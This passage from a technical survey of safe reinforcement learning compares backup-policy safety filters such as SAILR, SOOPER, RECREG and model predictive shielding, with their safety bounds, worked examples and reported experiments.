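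When Recovery RL violated a constraint, the recovery policy was often already in control. In the main block-lifting task, this was true of 95 to 98% of violations, depending on the type of recovery policy. The critic had detected the danger in these cases, but either too late or when the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. On the real robot the share was 0%, so the critic had not detected the danger in any of the violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic's warnings to call a human supervisor if a good recovery policy is hard to learn.

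### When the backup fails nine times in ten

Refusing an action helps only if the replacement is better. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, therefore compare the proposed action with the one the backup policy would take. Their method, SAILR, refuses an action if

$$\bar Q(s, a) - \bar Q(s, \mu) > \eta.$$

Here $\bar Q(s, a)$ estimates the failure risk if the backup policy $\mu$ takes over after action $a$, and $\bar Q(s, \mu)$ is the same estimate when $\mu$ also chooses the first action. The margin $\eta$ is the extra risk the filter allows.

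A walking robot might have a backup policy that freezes its joints. Freezing leads to a fall in 0.1% of cases when the robot is standing steadily, but in 90% after a stumble. The table compares a fixed limit of 25% with a relative rule that has a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Situation | Proposed action | Risk if the backup policy then takes over | Fixed limit | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
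| Steady | slow step | 2% | permits | permits |
| Steady | fast step | 12% | permits | refuses |
| Stumbling | step to regain balance | 88% | refuses | permits |
| Stumbling | freeze | 90% | refuses | permits |
| Stumbling | lean further forward | 97% | refuses | refuses |

After the stumble, the fixed limit rules out every action, including the backup policy's own. The filter then hands control to the backup policy, and the robot falls nine times in ten. The relative rule permits any action whose risk is at most 95%, so the task policy can try to regain the robot's balance. The 88% is the chance of a fall if the robot freezes immediately after the step. If the task policy takes a second good step instead, the chance may be much lower.

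The relative rule is stricter when the backup policy works well. It forbids the fast step because freezing carries almost no risk, so the extra 12% is avoidable. With a margin of zero, the rule permits only actions that are at least as safe as the backup policy's choice.

The relative rule may permit an unsafe action. If someone can press an emergency stop or call for help, a fixed limit is a better way to decide when to raise the alarm. The relative rule is a more sensible way to choose an action when the backup policy is the only alternative.

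### SAILR's safety bound

Wagener and colleagues prove that the filtered policy is almost as safe as running the backup policy from the start. If the margin is zero and the risk estimates are exact, no permitted action raises the risk of having the backup policy take over immediately, so the risk over the whole run cannot exceed the backup policy's risk at the start. The backup policy only needs to be safe from the starting state.

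For nonzero margins and imperfect estimates, the bound is

$$\bar V^{\pi'}(s_0) \le \bar Q(s_0, \mu) + \frac{\min(\sigma + \eta,\ 2\gamma)}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The left side is the failure risk of the filtered policy $\pi'$ from the starting state $s_0$, with a violation at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The first term on the right is the estimated risk of the backup policy. In the second, $\sigma$ measures how far the estimates can understate the danger from one step to the next. Precisely, it is a number for which every safe state and action satisfy

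$$\bar Q(s, a) + \sigma \ge c(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\bar Q(s', \mu)\right].$$

Division by $1 - \gamma$ makes the bound sensitive to small errors. Suppose the backup policy has a risk of 1% from the start and $\gamma = 0.99$. If $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are both zero, the filtered policy's risk is also at most 1%. If they add up to 0.0001, the bound is 2%. At 0.01, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

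SAILR also trains the task policy to avoid refusals, so that engineers can remove the filter afterwards. If the trained policy's return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible in a version of the problem that deducts 1 point for a refusal, its risk without the filter exceeds the bound above by at most $\epsilon$.

### SAILR's experiments

Wagener and colleagues used two simulated robots. The first earned reward for driving quickly around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it could not follow the whole circle. Its backup policy was to brake. The second, a running robot called the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. They repeated the experiments 10 times for the first robot, with 2 million training steps per run, and 8 times for the second, with 5 million.

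On the half-cheetah, SAILR violated safety constraints orders of magnitude less often than the methods that train a constrained policy, and its returns after training were comparable to those of constrained policy optimization. On the driving robot, all three versions of SAILR beat the other methods on return, safety after training and violations during training.

These results do not confirm the bound, however, because most of the experiments used margins too large for it. The filter evidently worked far better than the theory guarantees. The version with a neural-network critic used $\eta = 0.08$, which adds 8 to a bound on a probability when $\gamma = 0.99$. A sharper inequality in the proof gives a limit of 89% for that margin, even with a perfect backup policy and no estimation error. The half-cheetah with a planning backup policy used a margin of 0.2. Only the versions of the driving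 robot that simulated the backup policy with a model used a margin of zero.

Two training choices also helped the driving robot's critic. The researchers simulated the backup policy from 10 million combinations of states and actions spread evenly over the whole range. They also replaced the yes-or-no cost with one that rises as the robot approaches the boundary, which made the filter intervene earlier.

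### SOOPER counts the cost already incurred

Neither a fixed limit nor a relative rule depends on what happened earlier in the run. That is reasonable if the first violation ends the run, but many systems can survive some harm. For those systems, a constrained problem sets a budget $d$ for the total discounted cost, and an action that was acceptable at the start may be too risky once the agent has used most of the budget.

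Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build this into a filter called SOOPER. It permits the task policy's action at step $t$ only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c(s_k, a_k)}_{\text{cost so far}} + \gamma^t\, \hat Q^\mu_c(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

The second term is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the backup policy takes over after the action. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over immediately.

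Suppose the budget is 10, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the estimated future cost at step 50 is 8. Discounting to the start of the run reduces the 8 to 4.8. If the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, the total is 8.8 and the filter allows the action. If it has incurred 6, the total is 10.8 and the filter rejects the same action in the same state. The pair $(s, a)$ alone therefore no longer determines whether the action is allowed, unless the state includes the cost so far.

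The pessimism comes from a learned model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. SOOPER simulates the backup policy in the model and adds a penalty for uncertainty $\sigma_n$ to the cost at every step:

$$\hat Q^\mu_c(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \bigl(c(s_k, a_k) + \lambda\, \lVert \sigma_n(s_k, a_k) \rVert\bigr) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

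If $\lambda$ is large enough, this is an upper limit on the true expected cost under every model that fits the data. The penalty is high in unfamiliar regions, so the backup policy takes over early there. As the agent gathers data, the penalty shrinks and the filter permits more actions.

Because costs are discounted to the start of the run, later harm counts for less. Suppose that a fall costs 1, the budget is 0.25 and the agent has incurred no cost yet. At the first step, a 90% risk of an immediate fall counts as 0.9, which is far over the budget. At step 200, the same risk counts as only 0.12, so the filter can permit the action if the uncertainty penalty is small. This is consistent with a budget for discounted cost, but few operators would consider a fall less serious because it happened later.

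### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. As with any budget for expected cost, a single run can still exceed it. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero.
- The dynamics, reward, cost and model uncertainty change gradually with the state and action, at rates with known limits.
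- The true dynamics are regular enough for the agent to learn them from limited data, and the model's error bars contain them.
- The backup policy meets the budget under every model that fits the initial knowledge. In every state, its expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget.

The last assumption is much stronger than SAILR's, which requires a safe backup policy only from the start of a run. In return, Wendl and colleagues get a stronger performance guarantee. They prove that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

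They object that SAILR's guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, but comes with no conditions that ensure this. The bound in question is

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \le \frac{2}{1 - \gamma}\, P(\text{the filter would interrupt } \pi^*) + \epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy SAILR is trying to match and $\hat\pi$ is the one it learns. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the filter would interrupt the best policy with a probability of 10%, the learned policy could fall short by 20 points however long it trains.

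The objection is largely right. Wagener and colleagues acknowledge this loss and show that it disappears if the best policy is perfectly safe and the filter compares it with the safest possible backup policy. They do not show that learning leads to such a filter. SOOPER's proof supplies this step by showing that the filter interrupts the best policy less and less as the model becomes more accurate.

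### SOOPER on benchmarks and a race car

In the first set of experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained backup policies in simulators whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. SOOPER then continued learning in the test environment. On each of the five tasks, it stayed within the cost budget throughout training and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. The other methods, which included SAILR, started from the same backup policies. The researchers measured costs without a discount, which makes the results more reassuring than the discounted guarantee alone.

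SOOPER also worked with a backup policy trained only on 2 million recorded transitions, and on a task of balancing a pole using small grayscale images.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller acted 60 times per second, with delays in the steering and the position measurements. The backup policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER learned to earn about twice the backup policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout. These experiments can't directly test the proof's assumptions, and the practical version uses a group of neural networks whose disagreement only approximates the required error bars.

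### RECREG counts early and late failures equally

*RECREG* goes back to the probability of ever violating a constraint, and removes the discount. For a backup policy $\mu$, an action $a$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the safe set is

$$S(\mu, a, \varepsilon) = \left\{s : P_\mu(\text{a violation ever occurs} \mid s, a) < \varepsilon\right\}.$$

The filter permits the task policy's action $a$ at step $t$ if the current state is in $S(\mu, a, \varepsilon_t)$. Since the risks at separate steps add up, the limits $\varepsilon_t$ must sum to no more than the risk allowed for the whole run. The backup policy must also meet that overall limit from the start.

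The states can include a memory of earlier events. In one experiment, based on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so whether a position is acceptable depends on how long the diver has been on board. *RECREG* therefore adds a small automaton that tracks the relevant events, and includes the automaton's state as part of the overall state.

The backup policy learns to make violations as unlikely as possible, but an ordinary discount can make it choose a riskier route if failure there would come later. Suppose one route has a 30% chance of failure after 200 steps, while another has a 10% chance after 10 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted risks are about 0.04 and 0.09, so a policy that minimises discounted risk picks the first route, even though it is three times as likely to fail.

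*RECREG* avoids this through *eventual discounting*, which applies no discount until a violation occurs. After a violation, the system stays in a failed state and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, now with the usual discount. Every failed run therefore costs $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, whenever it failed, and every safe run costs 0. The expected cost is

$$\frac{P(\text{a violation ever occurs})}{1 - \gamma},$$

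so the policy with the lowest cost is also the one with the lowest probability of failure.

The filter evaluates actions only by the backup policy's risk, so a risky task policy does not cause it to reject an otherwise acceptable action. According to *RECREG*, this makes the filter less restrictive than Recovery RL. As the backup policy improves, the safe set grows towards the maximal probabilistic safe set, which is defined using the best possible policy.

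### Three levels of prior knowledge

The method has three modes for problems with finitely many states and actions:

| Mode | How the system obtains the failure risk | When the safety guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | calculates it from known transition probabilities | from the first step of training |
| Model-based | estimates the probabilities by counting transitions, then calculates the risk | with high probability, after enough visits to every state-action pair |
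| Model-free | learns the risk directly through Bellman updates | in the limit of endless learning |

All three modes assume that if an action's total risk reaches the limit, its risk within some finite number of steps $H^*$ also reaches it.

The number of visits in the model-based mode is very large. It grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H^*}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |\mathcal S| \log\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta},$$

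where $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 100 states, $H^* = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, this comes to 100 million visits per state-action pair, before the logarithm and any constant factor. The visits must include dangerous pairs, so the guarantee cannot protect the agent while it collects the data. Only the exact mode suits a machine that must never fail, and it requires engineers to know the probabilities already.

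### RECREG's results

In small test environments such as grid worlds and a simple version of Pacman, *RECREG* reached the required probability of safety in almost all cases without being given the transition probabilities. Recovery RL and the other methods reached it less consistently. The figures are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out violations from the early episodes, when the filter had learned the least.

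In a separate comparison, the exact mode and an earlier method, ProbShield, both had full knowledge of the transition probabilities. ProbShield divides the permitted risk among the possible next states, which is more flexible in principle but makes the agent's choice at each step much more complicated.

| Task | Required safety | Safety: RECREG | Safety: ProbShield | Return: RECREG | Return: ProbShield |
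|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned the higher return on every task. Each method fell short of the required safety level on one task, by no more than the reported margin of error.

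Seaquest has far too many states to list, so the system learns a model of the game from its images. It uses the model to simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy many times, and takes the share of simulated runs with a violation as the risk. This version had higher returns than the safe alternatives and a low violation rate under two different rules. The rule about surfacing within 30 steps is the more informative test, because the other rule mostly describes good play, such as not running out of oxygen, and even an agent with no safety mechanism rarely broke it.

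The safety theorem does not cover the Seaquest experiments, which used a fixed limit of 1% at every step. A game can last 27,000 steps, so the limits can add up to far more than 100%. *RECREG* notes that choosing the limits freely in this way gives up the formal guarantee.

### What the task policy learns from a refusal

A filter changes the data from which the task policy learns. If the task policy proposes one action and the robot carries out another, the training algorithm needs some way to score the proposal. The four methods score it differently:

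| Method | Result credited to the refused action |
|---|---|
| Recovery RL | the reward and next state that the recovery policy's action produced |
| SAILR | a penalty, after which the run ends |
| SOOPER | a pessimistic estimate of the return the backup policy would earn, after which the simulated run ends |
| RECREG | a value of zero |

Recovery RL effectively treats the filter as part of the environment, recording the result of the recovery policy's action as if the task policy's proposed action had produced it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. But if the recovery policy happens to produce a good result, nothing trains the task policy to stop proposing the dangerous action. *RECREG* makes this objection and instead assigns refused actions a value of zero. That works only if rewards are never negative, since otherwise a refused action could be valued above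 a safe one.

SAILR's penalty lets engineers remove the filter later, but this depends on the relative rule. Under that rule, the filter permits at least the action with the lowest estimated risk in every state, so a policy can always avoid the penalty. A fixed limit may refuse every action in a state, and the task policy may then incur the penalty in exchange for a reward on the way to that state.

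For example, suppose that entering a doomed state earns 1 point and the next step brings a penalty of 1, while staying away earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, entering is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 points, so without the filter, the best policy enters and then fails. A larger penalty would prevent this here, though the size needed again grows with the delay before the penalty.

Wagener and colleagues saw a similar failure on the half-cheetah. A filter that looked only one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once they removed the filter. They think this was probably because the filter sometimes rejected every available action. Policies trained with a filter that looked 16 steps ahead remained safe.

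SOOPER's score gives the task policy a different incentive. If the backup policy would earn 20 points from the current state and a permitted alternative would earn 30, the task policy learns to take the alternative. If the alternative would earn only 15, the task policy learns to trigger the backup policy. This is harmless while the filter is in place, but the task policy may be unsafe without it.

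## Unsafe because the backup policy cannot return to a known safe region

The min-reward and the failure risk both depend on everything that happens after the action, but a simulation of the backup policy has to stop eventually, and harm may occur just after it does. To rule this out, a stricter definition requires the backup policy to avoid harm and also reach a region where engineers already know it can stay safe forever.

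### Recoverability

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives a plain version for systems without randomness. Let $S_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of states that violate no constraint. An *invariant set* $S_{\text{inv}}$ is a region inside it that the backup policy $\mu$ never leaves once it has entered. A state $s_0$ is *recoverable* if the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ that follow under the backup policy satisfy

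$$s_t \in S_{\text{inv}} \text{ for some } t \le N, \qquad s_i \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } i \le t.$$

An action is safe if it leads to a recoverable state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same definition to compare three kinds of filter.

The toy turbine has a suitable end region, in which the fuel is at 0.40 or 0.45 and the humming is at most 1. There the backup policy alternates between the two fuel levels, and the humming never rises above 1 again. From a fuel level of 0.6 and humming of 4.5, the three actions compare as follows:

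| Action | Backup steps until the turbine is in the region | Violation on the way | $N = 20$ | $N = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 11 | no | safe | safe |
| Keep | 14 | no | safe | unsafe |
| Increase | arrives eventually | yes | unsafe | unsafe |

The end region matters most when harm would come after the last step checked. Suppose a tram is travelling at 16 m/s towards a fallen tree 130 m ahead, and its brakes reduce its speed by 1 m/s every second. If it brakes now, it stops after 128 m. If it coasts for one second first, it is 114 m from the tree, and ten seconds of braking take it another 110 m. If the check only covers collisions during those ten seconds, coasting passes. But the tram is still moving at 6 m/s with 4 m to go, and it hits the tree in the eleventh second of braking. If the check also requires the tram to finish in an end region that contains only stationary trams,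 coasting fails.

With $N = 10$, braking immediately fails too, because the tram needs 16 seconds to stop. With $N = 16$, braking passes but coasting still fails. A horizon that is too short therefore makes the recoverability test too strict, whereas it makes a plain look-ahead too lenient. Bastani points out that a check can reject the action if it runs out of computing time.

The test can also reject an action that the task policy would have completed safely. Suppose a delivery robot must not stop on a railway crossing, and its backup policy brakes to a standstill. A takeover one step after the robot enters the crossing would strand it on the tracks, so the filter stops it at the barrier. If the task policy drove on for five more steps before the takeover, the robot would stop on the far side. Bastani's filter, model predictive shielding (MPS), considers only a takeover after one step.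 Kim and colleagues show that MPS is a special case of gatekeeper, a filter that would let the robot cross because it looks for the latest takeover that still ends in the safe region.

### Returning home with a chosen probability

Hans and colleagues had already required a safe policy to bring the system back from critical states. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety solely as the ability to return. One of their examples is a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out.

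Their agent leaves a home state $s_{\text{home}}$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a recall at a random time $T$. A return policy $\pi_r$ then tries to bring it home. The agent does not know the dynamics $P$, but has a belief $\beta$ that assigns a probability to each possibility. The outbound policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[\Pr\left(\pi_r \text{ reaches } s_{\text{home}} \text{ from } s_T \mid P, \pi_o\right)\right] \ge \delta.$$

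A single return policy has to be used for all the possible dynamics. Suppose a skier is in a valley with a lift at one end, equally likely to be the north or the south, and cannot leave the other end after going there. A way home exists in both cases, but a skier who doesn't know which end has the lift gets home only half the time.

Planning with the average of the possible dynamics would hide this kind of risk. Suppose a door behind the agent either always opens when pushed or never does, again with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 50%, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually, when its true chance of getting home is only 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise Hans and colleagues for relying on the best estimate of the dynamics and ignoring its uncertainty.

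They also prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that computers can handle. It uses the average dynamics $\bar P$, but adds a negative correction wherever the belief is uncertain:

$$\sigma(s, a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\min\left(0,\ P(s' \mid s, a) - \bar P(s' \mid s, a)\right)\right].$$

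For the door, the correction is −0.25 for each of the two outcomes, so the total correction for each push is −0.5. This makes the lower bound on the probability of return 0, although the true probability is 0.5. The algorithm was similarly cautious in one of the paper's grid worlds, where it made a move with an 80% chance of leaving a way back only when $\delta$ was 0.6 or lower. In both cases, the bound implies a probability of failure twice the true one.

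Using this cautious bound splits the problem into two standard ones. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above $\delta$. It could handle grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. On small maps with steps of different heights, it uncovered the whole map, while an ordinary exploration method got stuck partway.

Moldovan and Abbeel object to labelling state-action pairs as safe or unsafe. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of stranding the agent, and the required probability of return is $\delta = 0.8$. A policy can use the action twice before going home, since it returns with probability 0.81, but a third use lowers that probability to 0.73. The objection applies only if the designer accepts some risk. With known dynamics and $\delta = 1$, an action is unsafe whenever it could lead to a state without a certain way home, whatever the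 agent did before.

This definition does not treat harm separately from the inability to return. An agent that violates a constraint but can still return to the known safe region counts as safe, so a designer who wants to prevent violations along the way has to model them as states the agent cannot leave.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, treat harm and return as separate requirements. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. Given a set $S$ of states that the agent already knows to be safe, it may expand only into

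$$R(S) = R^{\text{safe}}(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}\left(R^{\text{safe}}(S),\ S\right).$$

- $R^{\text{safe}}(S)$ contains the states that the agent can classify as safe from what it knows about $S$. If the safety value changes by at most 1 per metre, the threshold is 3 and a spot has a value of 5, then everything within 2 m of that spot is safe.
- $R^{\text{reach}}(S)$ contains $S$ and the states one step away from it.
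- $\bar R^{\text{ret}}$ contains the states with a path back to $S$, of any length, that passes only through safe states.

A rover might be able to roll down a small drop onto a flat ledge but not climb back up. Such a ledge could meet the first two conditions and still fail the third.

The agent learns the safety values with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. The agent is given the exact state each action leads to, so it can search for a way back and doesn't need a backup policy.

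Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, consider this knowledge unrealistic in new environments. Their agent has to learn where actions lead, but it knows a limit on how quickly the outcome can change with the state and action. Suppose an action took a robot to a certain spot, and the robot now considers the same action from a state 2 m from where it started. If outcomes can differ by at most 1.5 times the distance between the starting states, the robot must land within 3 m of that spot. If the limit is correct and every state in that circle has a guaranteed way back to the initial safe set, the action is certain to be safe.

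The sources differ in what they assume the agent knows:

| Source | Where actions lead | What counts as harm | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | a belief over possible dynamics | failure to return | computed from the belief |
| Turchetta and colleagues | known exactly | a low safety value, learned from noisy measurements | found by search |
| Bıyık and colleagues | unknown, with a known limit on how quickly outcomes change | failure to return | deduced from observed transitions |
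| Bastani | known exactly | leaving a given safe set | a backup policy |

### Shielding with learned dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a backup policy with learned dynamics in systems that have random disturbances and noisy sensors.

For a given sequence of disturbances and sensor errors, a state is recoverable if the system stays safe throughout and visits the invariant set when the task policy takes one action and the backup policy then acts for the rest of the horizon $N$. A state is *$\varepsilon$-recoverable* if this happens with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The filter, called a shield, lets the task policy act only in such states. As in *RECREG*, the per-step limits add up, so a limit of 0.01% at each of 200 steps allows a total risk of 2%.

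The definition as written has a loophole because it counts a visit to the invariant set even if that visit comes before the task policy's action. A stationary tram is already in the set, so setting off towards a collision just beyond the horizon would count as safe. The algorithm avoids this by requiring the system to be in the invariant set at step $N$.

The backup policy is a linear controller:

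$$\mu(s) = a_{\text{eq}} - K(s - s_{\text{eq}}).$$

Here $s_{\text{eq}}$ is a resting state, such as a cart with its pole upright, and $a_{\text{eq}}$ is the action that keeps the system there. The matrix $K$ sets how strongly the controller corrects each deviation. The invariant set is a many-sided region around the resting state. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that engineers supply both the controller and the region. In their experiments, they derived the controllers from the simulators' dynamics, so only the shield had to learn those dynamics.

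The shield checks an action in four steps:

1. A Gaussian process, trained on the agent's experience, predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction.
2. The shield feeds this uncertain state back into the model to predict the following one, approximating each result by a normal distribution.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around the likely states at each step.
4. It accepts the task policy's action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set.

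The alternative is to simulate many random runs, but about 46,000 runs would all have to succeed to establish a 99.99% chance of recovery with 99% confidence. For the cart and pole with $N = 20$, simulating only 5,000 runs took 36 seconds. The ellipsoid method took 1.7 seconds, which is still too slow for many robots.

The safety proof assumes that the system starts in the invariant set, that the model's error bars are correct and that the normal approximation is accurate. In statistical tests, the approximation mostly held for the cart and pole, but it failed at every step from 12 to 20 in one obstacle task. With 5,000 samples, such tests detect even small deviations from normality.

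The ellipsoids are also too small. The shield sets their size using the normal distribution for a single variable, but the cart and pole have four variables, so an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99% of the probability contains about 99.2%. The 0.01% limit still holds for any one straight boundary at one step, but the combined risk across several boundaries and steps can exceed it.

Goodall and Belardinelli repeated each experiment five times. They compared their shield with MPS, which had the exact dynamics and no noise, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which had no backup policy. Their shield and MPS were both 100% safe at the end of training in every task.

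| Task | Return: learned shield | Return: MPS | Return: CPO | Safety: CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Balance a pole, with reward for moving | 31 | 43 | 152 | 98% |
| Drive an underpowered car uphill | 91 | 85 | −30 | 99.5% |
| Steer past an obstacle (second layout) | 23 | −2 | 15 | 94% |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 98% |

The learned shield had or tied for the highest return among the perfectly safe methods in seven of the ten tasks. It did not prevent all violations during training, because some occurred before the model was accurate.

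The hopping robot's score of exactly 1,000 in 1,000 steps means that it did not fall but made no progress, since it earns 1 point for every step without a fall and extra for moving forward. The invariant set around its standing position was so small that the shield intervened at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli also used simulated runs, not a proof, to check that the set was invariant.

### Scoring safe arrival

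A better backup policy can make more states recoverable without enlarging the end region. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains one for this purpose with a *safe-arrival value*. If the system reaches the end region in $k$ steps without a failure on the way, the value is $\beta^k$, where $\beta$ is a discount factor below 1. If the system fails first or never arrives, the value is 0. For a system without randomness, the Bellman equation is

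$$Q^\mu_{\text{SA}}(s, a) = b(s) + \beta\, c(s)\, Q^\mu_{\text{SA}}\left(s', \mu(s')\right),$$

where $b(s)$ is 1 inside the end region and 0 elsewhere, and $c(s)$ is 1 in states that are neither in the region nor failures. On the turbine with $\beta = 0.99$, "decrease" takes 12 steps including the action itself, so its value is 0.886. "Keep" takes 15 steps and has a value of 0.860, while "increase" has a value of 0.

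Discounting is less of a problem here than it is for a min-reward or a failure risk. It cannot make a late failure look acceptable, because any run that fails before arriving has a value of exactly 0. The equation also has only one solution. With randomness, however, a slow route can have the same value as a risky one. At $\beta = 0.99$, a certain arrival after 69 steps scores 0.50, the same as a 50% chance of arriving immediately.

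At run time, the filter checks whether an action is safe by simulating the backup policy with the known dynamics, not by using the learned value. A proven linear controller takes over inside the end region. As with the min-reward test, a poor backup policy makes the filter stricter but not unsafe.

In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3 m ceiling, as closely as it could without crossing the ceiling. The trained backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. The typical position error was 0.59 m with the trained policy and 1.34 m with the hand-designed one, and neither version crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test runs. The method needs accurate known dynamics, so it does not replace a learned model like Goodall and Belardinelli's.

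### Systems that never rest

Bastani builds the end region from resting states, in which some action leaves the system's state unchanged, such as a robot standing, a quadcopter hovering or a swimming robot treading water. A fixed-wing drone has no such state in flight because it has to keep moving to stay up, so the end region would be empty and the test would reject every action. A min-reward or failure-risk test could still accept an action if the drone can circle without hitting anything, since those tests do not require it to reach an end region.

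Recoverability requires only an invariant set, though, and this can be the states of a repeating motion. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 30°, the drone flies a circle with a radius of about 40 m. In clear air, the states on this circle form an invariant set for a backup policy that keeps circling. The turbine's end region is similar, because its backup policy keeps switching between two fuel levels.

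Another option is to leave the changing quantity out of the state. In a lane-keeping task, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* includes a vehicle's speed, heading and distance from the centre of the lane in the state, but not how far it has travelled. Driving straight ahead at 5 m/s then counts as a resting state. This would not work with a wall across the road, because safety would depend on how far the vehicle had travelled.

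Some motions, such as circling, seem able to continue forever but can't. If the drone's state includes its battery charge, circling is no longer invariant because the charge runs down, so the backup policy has to land the drone.

### Harmless states with no way back

The definitions disagree on two earlier turbine examples. In one, the fuel valve jams while the humming is low. In the other, the policy whose worst reward is highest is used here as the backup policy after "decrease". It holds the fuel at 0.50 and never quiets the turbine.

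| Case | Best-policy grade | Min-reward and failure risk | Return to the end region | Kosoy's trap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve jams at 0.30 | safe | pass | fails | trap |
| Valve jams at 0.40 | safe | pass | passes | trap |
| Backup policy holds the fuel at 0.50 | safe | pass | fails | avoids traps |

The grades, the min-reward and the failure risk give the same verdict in all three cases because no reward falls below −1. Recoverability also depends on whether the turbine ends up at a fuel level of 0.40 or 0.45 with humming of at most 1. A valve jammed at 0.40 keeps the turbine in one of these states, even though the controller can no longer control the fuel. Kosoy's test rejects both jams because they permanently reduce reward, but accepts the third case because a different policy could still cut the fuel and earn more later.

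An engineer who considers a turbine jammed at 0.30 acceptable can add that state to the end region. The state is invariant because the fuel can't change and the humming only declines, so the action then counts as safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition does not allow this. If home is normal operation, the jammed turbine cannot return to it, so the action is unsafe even if the jammed state is harmless.

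## When a safe backup policy makes the next action safe

The min-reward, failure-risk and recoverability tests all judge an action by what the backup policy could do after it. The same argument supports all three:

1. The backup policy would cause no harm if it took over in the starting state.
2. The filter can predict what would happen if the backup policy took over after a proposed action.
3. The backup policy takes over as soon as the filter refuses an action.
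4. Therefore, there is always an action that the filter can permit, and the agent stays safe at every step.

The argument applies to any task policy. Bastani points out that this includes any neural network trained by reinforcement learning. If the assumptions hold, the agent is therefore as safe at the start of training as at the end.

### Proof for the worst-case test

A state is *covered* if the backup policy $\mu$ could run from it forever without a reward below $\tau$. The proof shows by induction that the agent visits only covered states.

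The starting state is covered by assumption. Now suppose that the state $s_t$ is covered. The backup policy's own action then passes the min-reward test, so there is at least one action that the filter can permit. There are two cases:

- The filter permits the task policy's action $a$. Its min-reward is at least $\tau$, so the reward for this step is at least $\tau$, and so is every later reward if the backup policy takes over in $s_{t+1}$. The state $s_{t+1}$ is therefore covered.
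- The filter refuses the action and the backup policy acts. Because $s_t$ is covered, this step does no harm. The rest of the backup policy's harmless run starts in $s_{t+1}$, so that state is covered too.

If chance affects the outcome, the same reasoning applies to every possible next state, since a worst-case test allows for all of them.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the matching proof for recoverability. Every recoverable state is safe, and the backup policy keeps the system in recoverable states. The filter in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) lets a robot take any action as long as it can still brake safely to a stop afterward.

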